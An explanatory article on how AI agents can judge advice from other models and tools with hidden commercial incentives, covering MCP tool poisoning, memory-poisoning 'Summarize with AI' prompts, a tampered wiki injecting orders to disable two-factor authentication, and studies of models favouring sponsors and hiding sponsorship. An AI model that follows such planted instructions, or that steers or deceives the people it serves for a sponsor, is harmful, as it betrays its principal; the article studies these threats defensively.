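# How AI agents should treat advice from other models whose incentives they cannot see

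## What it means for an agent to take advice from another model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in steps, using other software to do things like search the web, run code, fill in forms and place orders. Many of those steps depend on information the agent lacks, such as which laptop is good value or which of two code libraries is safe, so it queries another program, which may well use a language model too. The agent must then decide how far to act on the answer.

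Economists, philosophers and psychologists have long studied the same decision in people who consult doctors, brokers and salespeople. A shopper knows that the salesperson works for the shop, but an agent that calls an online tool may have only the tool's name and a description that its owner wrote. The agent cannot see whether somebody pays for the recommendations, what the owner told the tool to promote, or what the tool's training rewarded. Such a goal or payment is a hidden interest if the agent cannot observe it and it pulls the advice away from what is good for the person the agent works for.

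Taking advice from another model involves four parties. The agent is the AI system that receives the advice and has to act. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The adviser is the other model, or the tool with a model behind it, whose output the agent is considering. The operator is whoever runs the adviser and can instruct it or alter what it sends. The AI company Anthropic uses "operator" differently in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), where it means the businesses that build products on the company's model, Claude. Those businesses would count as principals under the definitions above.

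### Three cases

Suppose a principal wants a second-hand laptop. The agent finds several listings and calls a shopping tool, which recommends one. The tool's operator may earn money if the sale goes through. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, give the example of a shopping service that puts a paid product first in its results. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this kind of purchase in an experiment. An agent had to find the best deal among four real marketplace listings for the same item and avoid a scam, while a second model sent it suggestions.

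A coding agent faces a similar choice when it has to repair a security hole in a program. It can install a package of ready-made code from a public library or accept a pull request, which is a code change that someone else proposes. In Robinson and colleagues' coding task, the agent had four pull requests to choose from, and another model again advised it on which to accept. One pull request repaired the hole, while the other three either only appeared to repair it or opened new holes.

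The last case, about security guidance, comes from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave. A user asks an assistant to carry out the new security procedures on the company's internal wiki. Somebody has tampered with the page, and its routine updates are now mixed with instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. If a model maintains the wiki, that model is the adviser, and whoever controls it, legitimately or through a break-in, is its operator.

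The cases differ in how much the agent can check for itself. It can read a pull request line by line and, in many settings, run the code, though the agents in the experiment could not run it. A laptop's worn battery is discovered only after the sale. Security guidance often concerns threats the agent cannot observe, and a wrong step may let an intruder in before anyone notices.

### How advice reaches an agent

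Agents get much of this advice through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for calling external tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as an open standard to replace the separate connection that developers had to build for every new data source. The July 2026 revision of the specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines how a call works. The agent's software requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool expects. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the software sends the request, and the server returns a result. In the specification's example, the model requests the weather in New York and receives a short text reporting 72°F and partly cloudy conditions.

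The format doesn't distinguish measurements from opinions, so a shopping tool can return "the second listing is the best value" in the same field as a measurement. Servers may also return structured data that follows a published template. The agent's software can use the template to check that a price is a number, but not that the price is right or that the ranking is honest.

An agent that accepts bad advice often has the means to act on it at once. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, 67% of them for software development. Over that period, tools that change something in the world, rather than only read from it, rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

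According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), the software that runs agents copies the server's description of a tool, the descriptions of the tool's inputs and the tool's response into the model's context word for word, with no validation. The context is the text the model uses to work out its next step. By describing a tool as the best one for the job, the server's operator can therefore influence the agent before it has called anything.

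Advice also comes as a message from another agent, perhaps one to which the first agent delegated part of the work, or as a web page that a model wrote. Both end up in the first agent's context, where the principal's request, the product listings, the tool's recommendation and a buying guide are all text.

Under the *Model Spec*, a tool's response enters the conversation as a separate message with the role "tool", so the model has some indication of how the text arrived. The role doesn't show why anyone wrote the text or who paid for it. MCP lets a server attach notes on how its tools behave, but the specification requires the agent's software to treat these notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A "sponsored" label has the same weakness. As Pouryousef and colleagues point out, it is only more text in the context, and the model decides whether the user ever sees it.

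### Instructions, evidence and delegation

Advice is a claim about what the agent should do or which option is better, and it leaves the decision with the agent. Its value depends partly on who gives it. An agent can easily confuse advice with three other things that arrive in the same form.

An instruction is meant to be followed because of who gives it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules about which sources have that authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks sources from the company's own basic rules down through developers and users to tool messages and quoted text, which have no authority by default. The model should treat any instruction it finds there as information. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still described this ranking as the core of the *Model Spec*. Anthropic has the same rule for search results, documents and tool results, and extends it to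 what Claude's own subagents send back. Models do not always follow these rules. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during a July 2026 security incident, the company's agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed along, and one agent took a peer's message for authorisation.

Rules about authority determine only whom the agent should obey. Even when "buy the second laptop" carries no authority, it still implies that the second laptop is a good buy, which may be true. An agent that follows both companies' rules exactly still has to decide how much to believe that claim, and the ranking of sources doesn't help it decide.

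Raw evidence is material that the agent can inspect for itself. In the coding case, the note "this change closes the hole" is advice, while the changed lines of code are evidence, and they mean the same thing whoever submitted them. Test output is evidence if the agent ran the test itself, but if the adviser pastes in output from a test it says it ran, the agent has only the adviser's word for it. An adviser can also pass on only the genuine evidence that supports its advice.

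Delegation means handing over the decision, which principals often do on purpose and with good reason. When a user asks a coding assistant to build a feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to follow the project's README and AGENTS files, which hold working instructions for people and agents, because the user has implicitly given those files some authority that a random web page doesn't have. In the wiki case, OpenAI wants the assistant to stop and ask even though the user explicitly told it to follow the page, since no ordinary IT department would order those particular changes. An agent can also delegate without anyone's permission, as when it always buys whatever the shopping tool ranks first.

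These distinctions are harder to apply to a tool result that contains the sentence "remember this firm as a trusted source". Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) documents that companies already plant such sentences for AI assistants to pick up. The sentence is grammatically an instruction, and it comes from a source without authority, so the agent should not store it. It also contains the claim that the firm deserves trust, which is almost worthless as advice because a dishonest firm would want it there as much as an honest one would.

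When a comparison of laptop prices includes a sentence asking the agent to remember something, that sentence is evidence the agent can see directly. The comparison has no need to change the agent's memory. Whoever added the sentence was trying to affect later decisions, which is a reason to trust the rest of the result less. Storing the sentence would be close to delegation, because weeks later the agent would find it among its own notes, quite possibly with no record of where it came from.

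Advice can also be phrased as a command, as in "Install version 4.2, the older ones have a known flaw," so grammar is a poor guide here too. What matters is how the agent uses the text. It may weigh the recommendation and look up the flaw, but it goes wrong if it installs the new version merely because it was told to.

### Mistaken, interested and hostile advisers

Bad advice has several causes, and they call for different responses. One cause is error by an adviser with no stake in the matter. For example, a model may recommend a package that was sound when its training data ended but has since been found to have a vulnerability. Such errors can be systematic, but nobody arranged them for gain, so the agent should assess the adviser's competence, meaning how well it can tell good options from bad ones. Anthropic takes this approach to established programming tools, whose output Claude may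 reasonably trust unless there is clear evidence of a fault.

An interested adviser, such as the shopping tool that earns a commission, favours some option for a reason other than its merits. Such an adviser is not working against the principal, and its advice is correct when the laptop that earns the commission is also the best one. The payment may not have changed the advice. Many of the paid links that Pouryousef and colleagues found were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission on a sale, but the researchers note that the results carrying them may have been ordinary search results. A commission shows that the operator had a motive to tilt the ranking, but not that it did so.

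A hostile adviser tries to make the principal worse off, or pursues a goal that requires it. Robinson and colleagues tested a malicious adviser of this kind, instructing it to steer the agent away from the best choice or towards the worst. They also gave it the correct answer to every task. That knowledge made it more dangerous, though it would improve an honest adviser's advice. In another condition, the adviser had the same knowledge but was instructed to help. In both conditions, the agent saw a "suggestion" from an external adviser, and its own instructions did not reveal the adviser's objective.

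An agent usually can't see the incentives behind the advice it gets. A single recommendation of a bad package could come from an outdated model, a paid placement or an attack. Advisers can also change, as when somebody breaks into a wiki page and alters its advice.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new information, gives a way to express how much a piece of advice is worth. It is simplest in terms of odds. Suppose an agent is considering a software package and, before it hears any advice, puts the chance that the package is sound at 40%. The odds are then 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. The rule is:

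posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the package is sound before the agent gets the advice, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this advice if the package is sound, divided by the probability of getting it if the package is not sound.

If an honest but fallible adviser recommends 80% of sound packages and 20% of unsound ones, its recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. This raises the odds that a package is sound from 2:3 to 8:3, and the probability from 40% to about 73%. If the package's maker pays the adviser to recommend it whether or not it is sound, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 40%. If the adviser is hostile and recommends 20% of sound packages and 80% of unsound ones, the ratio is 1/4, so its recommendation lowers the odds to 1:6 and the probability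 to about 14%.

Both halves of the ratio matter, because if an adviser recommends 90% of sound packages and also 90% of unsound ones, its recommendation carries no information. The agent can apply the same rule to the adviser. Robinson and colleagues built a procedure that does this by revising its estimate of whether the adviser is helpful or malicious according to how good the suggested action looks. This works only as far as the agent can judge the action without the adviser's help.

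In the example, the same sentence, "use this package", leaves the agent at 73%, 40% or 14%, and the agent cannot tell which figure applies. It may not know whether the adviser has an interest in the choice, or which way that interest points. The recommendation would be weak evidence if the adviser had a stake in this package, and stronger evidence if it had a stake in a rival. An agent that ignores every adviser stays at 40%, even when an honest source could have taken it to 73%. The agent therefore has to decide how much weight to give advice without knowing the adviser's interests.

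## How an adviser model comes to favour someone else

Researchers can test whether a hidden interest is affecting an adviser's recommendations by changing who benefits from a choice while keeping the options the same. If a shopping tool recommends laptop A when A's seller pays a commission and laptop B when B's seller does, and the laptops and their prices haven't changed, then the commission is affecting the advice. If the tool recommends A both times, it may still be wrong about A, but the commission isn't the reason. Several of the experiments below use this method and pick the sponsor at random. An agent making a purchase can rarely run this test, because it gets one recommendation and doesn't control who pays.

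An adviser model can come to favour someone else at several points between its training and its answer. Where this happens affects who gains and whether the adviser could report the bias if the agent asked.

| Route | Who gains | What the adviser could report if asked |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | The operator and its sponsors | The instruction, which is in its context, unless the operator also tells it to keep quiet |
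| Commissions | The operator | Often nothing, because the money goes to the operator and the model may never see a record of it |
| Text planted in the adviser's inputs or memory | Whoever planted the text | The text itself, though a stored note may not show where it came from |
| Training | The company that trained the model, or a firm that influenced the training data | Only a guess, because the model has no record of what its training rewarded |
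| Preferences nobody paid for | Usually firms that are already well known | That nobody pays for its advice, which is true but leaves the bias in place |

### Instructions to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, which is the text an operator places before a conversation, named some airlines as sponsors and encouraged the model to favour them but did not require it. A user then asked for a flight, and the model could choose between a sponsored flight and a non-sponsored one at roughly half the price. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial and ran 100 trials for every combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

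Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Newer models have since replaced these, but the spread is itself a problem because an agent that calls a tool often doesn't know which model is behind it.

In another experiment, the user had already chosen a non-sponsored airline and asked to book it. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least some of the time. When they did, they failed to mention the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had favoured sponsors less than most, left it out 98% of the time. All the models had the sponsorship arrangement in their context.

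Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two of the OpenAI models from the original study. The share of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17% to 81%, averaging 47% for the open models and 53% for the OpenAI pair. Such figures depend heavily on which model grades the replies. On the same 1,000 replies from the open models, one grader put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, and two others put it at 65% and 71%. The graders' estimates of how often the models hid the sponsorship ranged from 5% to 34%. The general result therefore looks solid, but the exact rates, especially for concealment, are less certain.

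Maier and colleagues then added text to the user's message asking the model to first put all the flights in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The added text was no more than thirty tokens (the word fragments that models process). Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models.

The table probably accounts for only part of the improvement. The request also included an instruction to choose on price, and one of the two flights was plainly cheaper. When the model was instead asked to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, with no mention of a table, the rates fell to 2.4% and 6.5%. An agent may therefore get most of the benefit by stating its principal's criterion. That is easy for flights on similar schedules, but harder for a used laptop or a code library, where no single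 number is enough to choose by. Stating the criterion also doesn't help with options that the adviser leaves off the list.

Instructions from the operator worked less well. When Maier and colleagues used the system prompt to tell GPT-4o to serve only the customer, it still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time. In the original study, the same kind of instruction often raised the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini above 90% instead of lowering them.

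Wu and colleagues tested whether models would promote sponsored products that harm the user. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which make short, very expensive loans, where this was necessary for the user's benefit. That condition gave the model good grounds to decline. Claude 4.5 Opus almost always declined, but every other model in this test recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. In the replication, the two OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials and the open models in 958 of 1,000.

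Maier and colleagues counted these promotions with a keyword search, which also catches replies that warn against payday loans. They read 30 replies by hand and estimated the overcount at below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish a figure that low. They did not try the table request on loans, but they argue that it wouldn't help because a person in distress can't shop around. An agent could compare lenders for that person, so the exception may apply less to agents than to people, but neither study tested this.

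### Commissions

A commission goes to the operator, so it can change the model's advice only if the operator acts on it, such as by writing an instruction, adjusting a ranking formula or choosing which options the model sees. The resulting bias need not favour a particular brand. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) points out that shopping sites charge sellers a percentage of the price, so a site earns more when a customer buys a more expensive version of the same thing. Pouryousef and colleagues found paid links in the output of tools that agents can already call.

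The size of a commission may be a poor guide to how strongly an adviser model favours a sponsor. Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo what the booking site would earn and how much money the user had. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The model had an instruction to favour sponsors and followed it about as readily for a small commission as for a large one. An agent therefore has little reason to trust a tool's advice more because the tool earns only 1%.

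Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, tried to measure how a commission changes the wording of travel advice. One model played a site that earns commission on a holiday package and wrote a message about it, while a plain template listed the same package's specifications. Another model played the traveller and rated how well the package seemed to fit, how trustworthy and risky it looked, and how urgent the offer felt. A fixed formula turned those ratings into a yes or no.

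Over 143 such pairs, the commission message won a net 11 extra acceptances with one traveller model (7.7 percentage points) and 5 with another (3.5 points). The smaller effect reached statistical significance only after Liu extended the sample to 270. Liu deliberately picked cases where the traveller model was nearly undecided and a message could change its decision, so the effect on ordinary travellers is probably smaller. The comparison also sets sales prose against a bare list of facts, so some of the difference may come from persuasive writing in general, which a site with no commission at stake might also produce.

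### Text planted in inputs and memory

An outsider can also make an adviser favour interests that its operator doesn't share. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Most were in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled message that asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free software for making the buttons is publicly available.

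This method gets around the rules about authority described earlier, because the sentence appears in the user's message box and looks like the user's own request. If the assistant later advises an agent, its operator can truthfully say it took no money.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many changed a recommendation. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce earlier behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot.

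Planted text can sway a model without containing an instruction. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) had three models choose between skincare products with identical specifications, one from a known brand and the rest from invented brands. With neutral descriptions, the models chose an invented brand about 4% of the time. Adding authority claims to its description, such as a made-up clinical trial, raised that to 73%, while adding warnings about limited stock raised it to only 12%. Chu and Hou estimate that the authority claims had the same effect as adding 0.17 stars to the product's rating.

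Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, ran a similar test in shopping, recruitment and the review of research papers. They created options slightly worse than the best one and added false endorsements or marketing language to them. Models often chose these options even though they could identify the better one. In cases like these, an adviser model can favour a seller even though nobody has paid or instructed it to.

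### Steering without a false statement

An adviser can favour a sponsor without saying anything false. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, flight time or stopovers in the booking experiment, even from models that heavily promoted the sponsored flight, so an agent that checked those details would have found nothing wrong.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments on how this works on people. In them, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books sponsored, so readers who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

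On an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of readers chose one. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not significantly higher. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade readers to take sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, and only 22.3% of those readers reported noticing any bias. Adding a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning lowered the share choosing sponsored books to 55.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade subtly, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and 14.6% noticed bias.

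The chatbots seldom made things up. They praised the sponsored books and undersold the others. Caveats and warnings were 55 percentage points more common in descriptions of unsponsored books, and perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. These two tactics were better predictors of a reader choosing a sponsored book than any form of praise. The models picked their own tactics in each conversation, so this is a correlation, and readers who were easy to persuade may have led the models to use these tactics more.

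The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the rest, and readers in all conditions were about equally willing to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. The experiments show that a model can redirect choices, but not that this left readers worse off. In a real shop, the products with the biggest advertising budgets may be worse than the others.

An adviser can favour someone even more simply by leaving information out. Liu notes that a travel assistant may compress a whole page of hotels into one sentence of advice, with no place for a "sponsored" tag. An agent that receives this sentence can check the hotel it names, but has no way to notice that a better one was left out.

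An adviser can also steer through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Pair A is much better on one feature (say, sound quality), pair B is much better on comfort, and they are equal on battery life. The adviser, which wants to sell B, asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A buyer who cares most about comfort answers "comfort", but so does a buyer who cares most about sound and slightly prefers comfort to battery life. The adviser recommends B to both. By Li's scoring, B is the better choice for the comfort lover (0.80 against 0.53 for A) and the worse choice for the sound lover (0.53 against 0.76 for A). Both buyers answered honestly, and the recommendation followed from their answers.

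Li tested this on 40 simulated purchases. A separate model made the final recommendation after seeing the products, the question and the answer, but not who the sponsor was. After neutral questions, it picked the sponsored product 40% of the time. This rose to 70% when the question-writer was told to ask about the sponsor's strong point and leave out the rival's. These instructions made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none. A simple recommender that used Bayes' rule was misled just as much, so the problem was the information, not the reasoning.

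When Li only told the question-writer that the platform would profit from one product, its questions did not change any of the buyers' choices. This is somewhat reassuring, though the buyers were simulated and all the products followed one simple pattern. An agent can also defend itself, as a busy shopper may not, by giving the adviser all of its principal's priorities at the start instead of only answering questions.

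Any list has to put something first, so the order of options can influence a choice even when everything said about them is true. In the shopping tests of *CAVEAT* (2026), moving a worse product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results raised an agent's purchases of it from 0 of 60 to 48 of 60. That effect is far bigger than the effect of first place on the e-book readers, but the two are hard to compare because the slots in *CAVEAT* were also labelled "sponsored", which some agents may take as a recommendation.

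### Preferences from training

A model can favour a company that its prompt doesn't mention. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 17,014 programming prompts, none of which included an instruction to favour a provider. The prompts covered 30 kinds of task for which several firms offer competing services, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech recognition programs, although the model's Chinese developer has no obvious stake in Google's sales.

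The models replaced a service that the user had already chosen in 11,582 of about 571,000 answers, or 2%, most often when the user wanted code debugged or translated into another programming language. One researcher asked Gemini-1.5-Flash, a Google model, to fix a program built on a free speech-recognition tool called Dragonfly, and the model rewrote it to use Google's paid service. When the researchers showed people changes like this, 87% did not notice.

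Popularity explains only part of the pattern. At the time, Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%, but Amazon's services appeared in more than 30% of the hosting code the models wrote, and Microsoft's in 2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the selection of training data and the training process contributed, but they had no access to either. A company could get the same results by training a model to favour its own services deliberately or by accident, and this study cannot distinguish the two.

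The seven models are now old, but later coding agents have strong preferences too. According to Amplifying's *How AI Coding Agents Choose Your Stack*, the system prompts of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex name no vendors. Yet when Amplifying gave Claude Code open-ended requests on new projects, it chose Stripe for payments 91% of the time and GitHub Actions for automated testing and release 94% of the time. These may be good choices, and no one has shown that the vendors paid for them, but they bring those vendors a great deal of business.

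Chu and Hou measured how strong such a preference is when a model has other information. They offered three models ten skincare products that were identical except for the name, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. In head-to-head comparisons, however, an invented brand won half the time if its rating was about 0.075 stars higher or its price was 7% lower. Across all conditions, brand accounted for 1.2% of the variation in rankings, position in the list for 6.5%, and ratings, prices and reviews together for 82.4%.

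A preference for known brands works mostly as a tie-breaker, and it does the principal little harm where ratings and prices are reliable. It may be sensible, since a name the model has never encountered could belong to a seller with no history. *LLM Biases* (2026) describes popularity and position bias as widely recognised features of the models themselves, which would make them failures of competence. These biases matter more for products like security software, where the agent has few measurements to go on and the brand name may decide the outcome.

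### When a model favours its maker's products

A cloud company's model might keep recommending that company's database even though nobody told it to and nobody earns a commission. It is not obvious whether this adviser has a hidden interest or only a bias.

A model's advice arguably involves a conflict of interest when its maker profits from every recommendation and also controls the training, because the maker can leave a lucrative bias uncorrected. Search engines raised this problem before language models did. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* notes that in 2018–19 a search for "TV" could put Apple's own apps at the top and Netflix somewhere in the 100s. It makes little difference to a competitor or a customer whether anyone at Apple intended this.

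Even when a model favours its maker, it may have learned the preference from public code that every company trains on. In Zhang and colleagues' data, Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash favoured Google in 8 of the 15 areas where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all compete, but Meta's Llama-3.1 also preferred Google to Amazon. OpenAI's two models seldom favoured Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main backers.

Comparing a model with other companies' models helps to separate the two explanations. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) measures bias this way, subtracting the preference that control models show for the same provider. If a company's model picks that company's database in 50% of projects and unrelated models pick it in 40%, only the extra 10 points need an explanation involving the company. Even that difference could be innocent, because the company may have trained its model on better examples of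 its own product, so that the model's code works better with that database.

A reasonable rule is to call a preference an interest if somebody's gain helps to explain why it arose or persists, even if nobody wrote an instruction to produce it. Under this rule, the 40 points that all the models share count as a common error, and the extra 10 count as a likely interest unless the maker can show another cause. The distinction matters because a company that profits from a bias has a reason to leave it alone after someone reports it, while a company with nothing at stake has good reason to correct it. An agent that asks a rival company's model for a second opinion may discover the extra 10 points, but it will not discover the 40 because the rival's model shares them.

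## What labels, silence and questioning reveal about an adviser

An agent may be able to learn about an adviser's interest without seeing it directly. Some operators label paid advice, and a missing label may also be evidence. The agent can question the adviser, and anyone with access to the adviser's model can test it for a preference that came from training.

### How often operators label paid results

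In a November 2026 census of MCP servers, Pouryousef and colleagues contacted 332,130 server addresses, of which 101,363 responded without a login and listed what they offered. They searched the servers' descriptions for signs of advertising and sent test queries to tools that only read data. They found evidence of ads on 579 of these servers (0.57%). Ads appeared in the query results of 226, and for the rest the evidence came only from the server's description. The researchers also read the code of 122,656 packages for running a server on one's own machine and found that 52 served ads.

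Few servers carry ads, but the ones that carry them disclose little about the ads. The researchers checked 6,499 ads for five kinds of disclosure drawn from US and EU rules.

| What the ad discloses | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| An explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| The reason for showing this ad | 5.5% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| A separation from ordinary results | 6.5% |
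| None of the five | 42.2% |

The links don't make up for missing labels, because 64.9% of them hide their destination. Most of these go through a redirect on the operator's own site, so the agent has to open the link to find out where it leads. The ads changed a good deal with the topic of the query and with whether the user seemed ready to buy, but the labelling did not. A tool that left ads unlabelled for a general question also left them unlabelled when the user wanted to spend money.

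The census gives a lower bound on advertising. Another 159,724 addresses required credentials, some servers leave no public trace, and fewer than half of the suitable tools returned a usable result. The researchers also sent only a few queries, on a few dates and from one location. More fundamentally, they could find only ads with an identifiable sign, such as a label, an affiliate code or the address of a known ad network. When an operator instructs a model to favour a sponsor, as in Wu and colleagues' flight-booking experiment, the reply may contain only a recommendation. Labelled ads are also easier to find than unlabelled ones, so even 9.3% may overstate how often operators label ads.

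The 0.57% figure counts every server once, however many agents call it, and most servers have nothing to sell, so it also isn't the chance that a particular recommendation is paid. That chance is probably much higher for an agent that is shopping.

Disclosure law doesn't suit AI agents well. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires clear and conspicuous disclosure. Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires an ad to be labelled as advertising and to show who is behind it and why this user is seeing it. Both rules assume that a person sees the ad and its label together, but an agent that calls a tool through MCP may buy the product without showing anyone the ad.

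Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose attaching a standard annotation to each paid item in a tool's result. It would identify the item as sponsored and give the advertiser, the server's reason for selecting it, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The agent's software could show these details to the user regardless of what the model wrote. They want the annotation to be part of MCP because operators place the ads themselves on about half of the 226 servers, and a standard adopted only by ad networks would miss those ads.

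The annotation's usefulness is limited because the operator would fill it in. Software could catch some false entries by comparing the annotation with the affiliate codes in the links, but it could not detect that an operator had told its model to praise a sponsor and declared nothing.

### When silence gives an adviser away

Economists have argued that an honest market would need no labelling rule. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it if they choose. If buyers assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out, sellers end up revealing everything, which economists call unravelling.

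Suppose four shopping tools earn commissions of 0%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and an agent trusts a tool less the more it earns. If no tool discloses its rate, the agent assumes each earns the average, 8.75%. The 0% and 5% tools therefore gain by proving their rates. The two tools still silent then average 15%, so the 10% tool also gains by disclosing. Only the 20% tool is left, and the agent can infer its rate from its silence. In the simplest case, where advisers are either paid or unpaid, every unpaid adviser proves that it is unpaid, so silence implies payment.

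The argument assumes that the adviser knows its own interest. An operator knows what commissions it earns, even if its model doesn't, but a preference that comes from training may be unknown to everyone.

The argument also assumes that the adviser can prove what it discloses, and this assumption fails most clearly for models. Grossman's and Milgrom's sellers can keep quiet but cannot lie, whereas a tool can return "we accept no payments" whether or not it is true. Payment sometimes leaves evidence, such as an affiliate code, but the lack of payment doesn't. To prove that it takes no payments, an operator would have to open its accounts and system prompt to an auditor, then show that the audited system is the one now answering the agent.

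Such an audit would cost money, but the argument holds only if proof is free. An honest operator that earns little from each call may decide that an audit isn't worth the price. Both paid advisers and some honest ones would then stay silent.

Finally, the agent has to know that the adviser could have disclosed whether it is paid. MCP has no standard field for sponsorship, so an honest operator has no obvious place to declare that it takes no money. Over 99% of the open servers in the census showed no evidence of ads. An agent that took silence to mean payment would wrongly accuse most of them.

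The assumption that almost every operator would rather look unpaid does hold fairly well. But where nobody can check, this preference leads to false denials of payment as readily as to honest disclosures.

If paid advisers have to label their advice and nearly all comply, a missing label suggests that the advice is unpaid. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a result is paid, and unpaid results never carry a label. If operators labelled 95% of paid results, a missing label would lower that chance to about 5%. In the census, however, 90.7% of ads had no explicit label. At that rate, a missing label lowers the chance only from 50% to 48%, so an agent can conclude almost nothing from it about whether the result is paid.

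### How people and buying agents respond to disclosure

Even an accurate disclosure of an adviser's incentives can make the advice more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars more closely suggested a figure. When the advisers earned more for accurate estimates, their suggestions averaged about $16. When they earned more for high estimates, the average was about $20 if the estimators didn't know about this incentive and about $24 if they did.

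The estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by less than the advisers had inflated it, and they earned less than estimators who didn't know. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and that they feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. In some economic models, too, a conflict can do less harm if it stays hidden. For both Li's simulated shoppers and Salvi and colleagues' e-book readers, the adviser's interest affected them through the conversation, which a label on the product doesn't change.

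Software agents react to labels. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a mock shopping page with eight products and randomly varied the tags, positions, prices and ratings. A "Sponsored" tag lowered a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" tag, the platform's own endorsement, raised it to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

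The agents gave a lot of credit to an endorsement from a platform that earns commissions and so has its own interests, even though they couldn't see its motives. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) similarly argues that agents may discount ordinary ad labels while giving more weight to signals that look organic or authoritative.

The penalty for the tag is also smaller than the benefit of the position an advertiser buys. Allouah and colleagues estimate that if a product with a 10% chance of being chosen in the bottom row moved to the top row and gained a "Sponsored" tag, its chance would rise to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. (These figures ignore the small effect of moving another product down.) These models date from 2025, but paid placement still affects newer ones. In *CAVEAT*, GPT-5.6-Sol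 on its low reasoning setting bought the best product every time on a neutral site, but 63% of the time once the site added sponsored placement.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, measured a much larger response to labels. An agent chose between two tools, one described neutrally and the other in sales language. Labelling the second tool "Sponsored" cut its share of the choices by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models, while the fifth, DeepSeek-V3, barely changed its choices. A general warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points.

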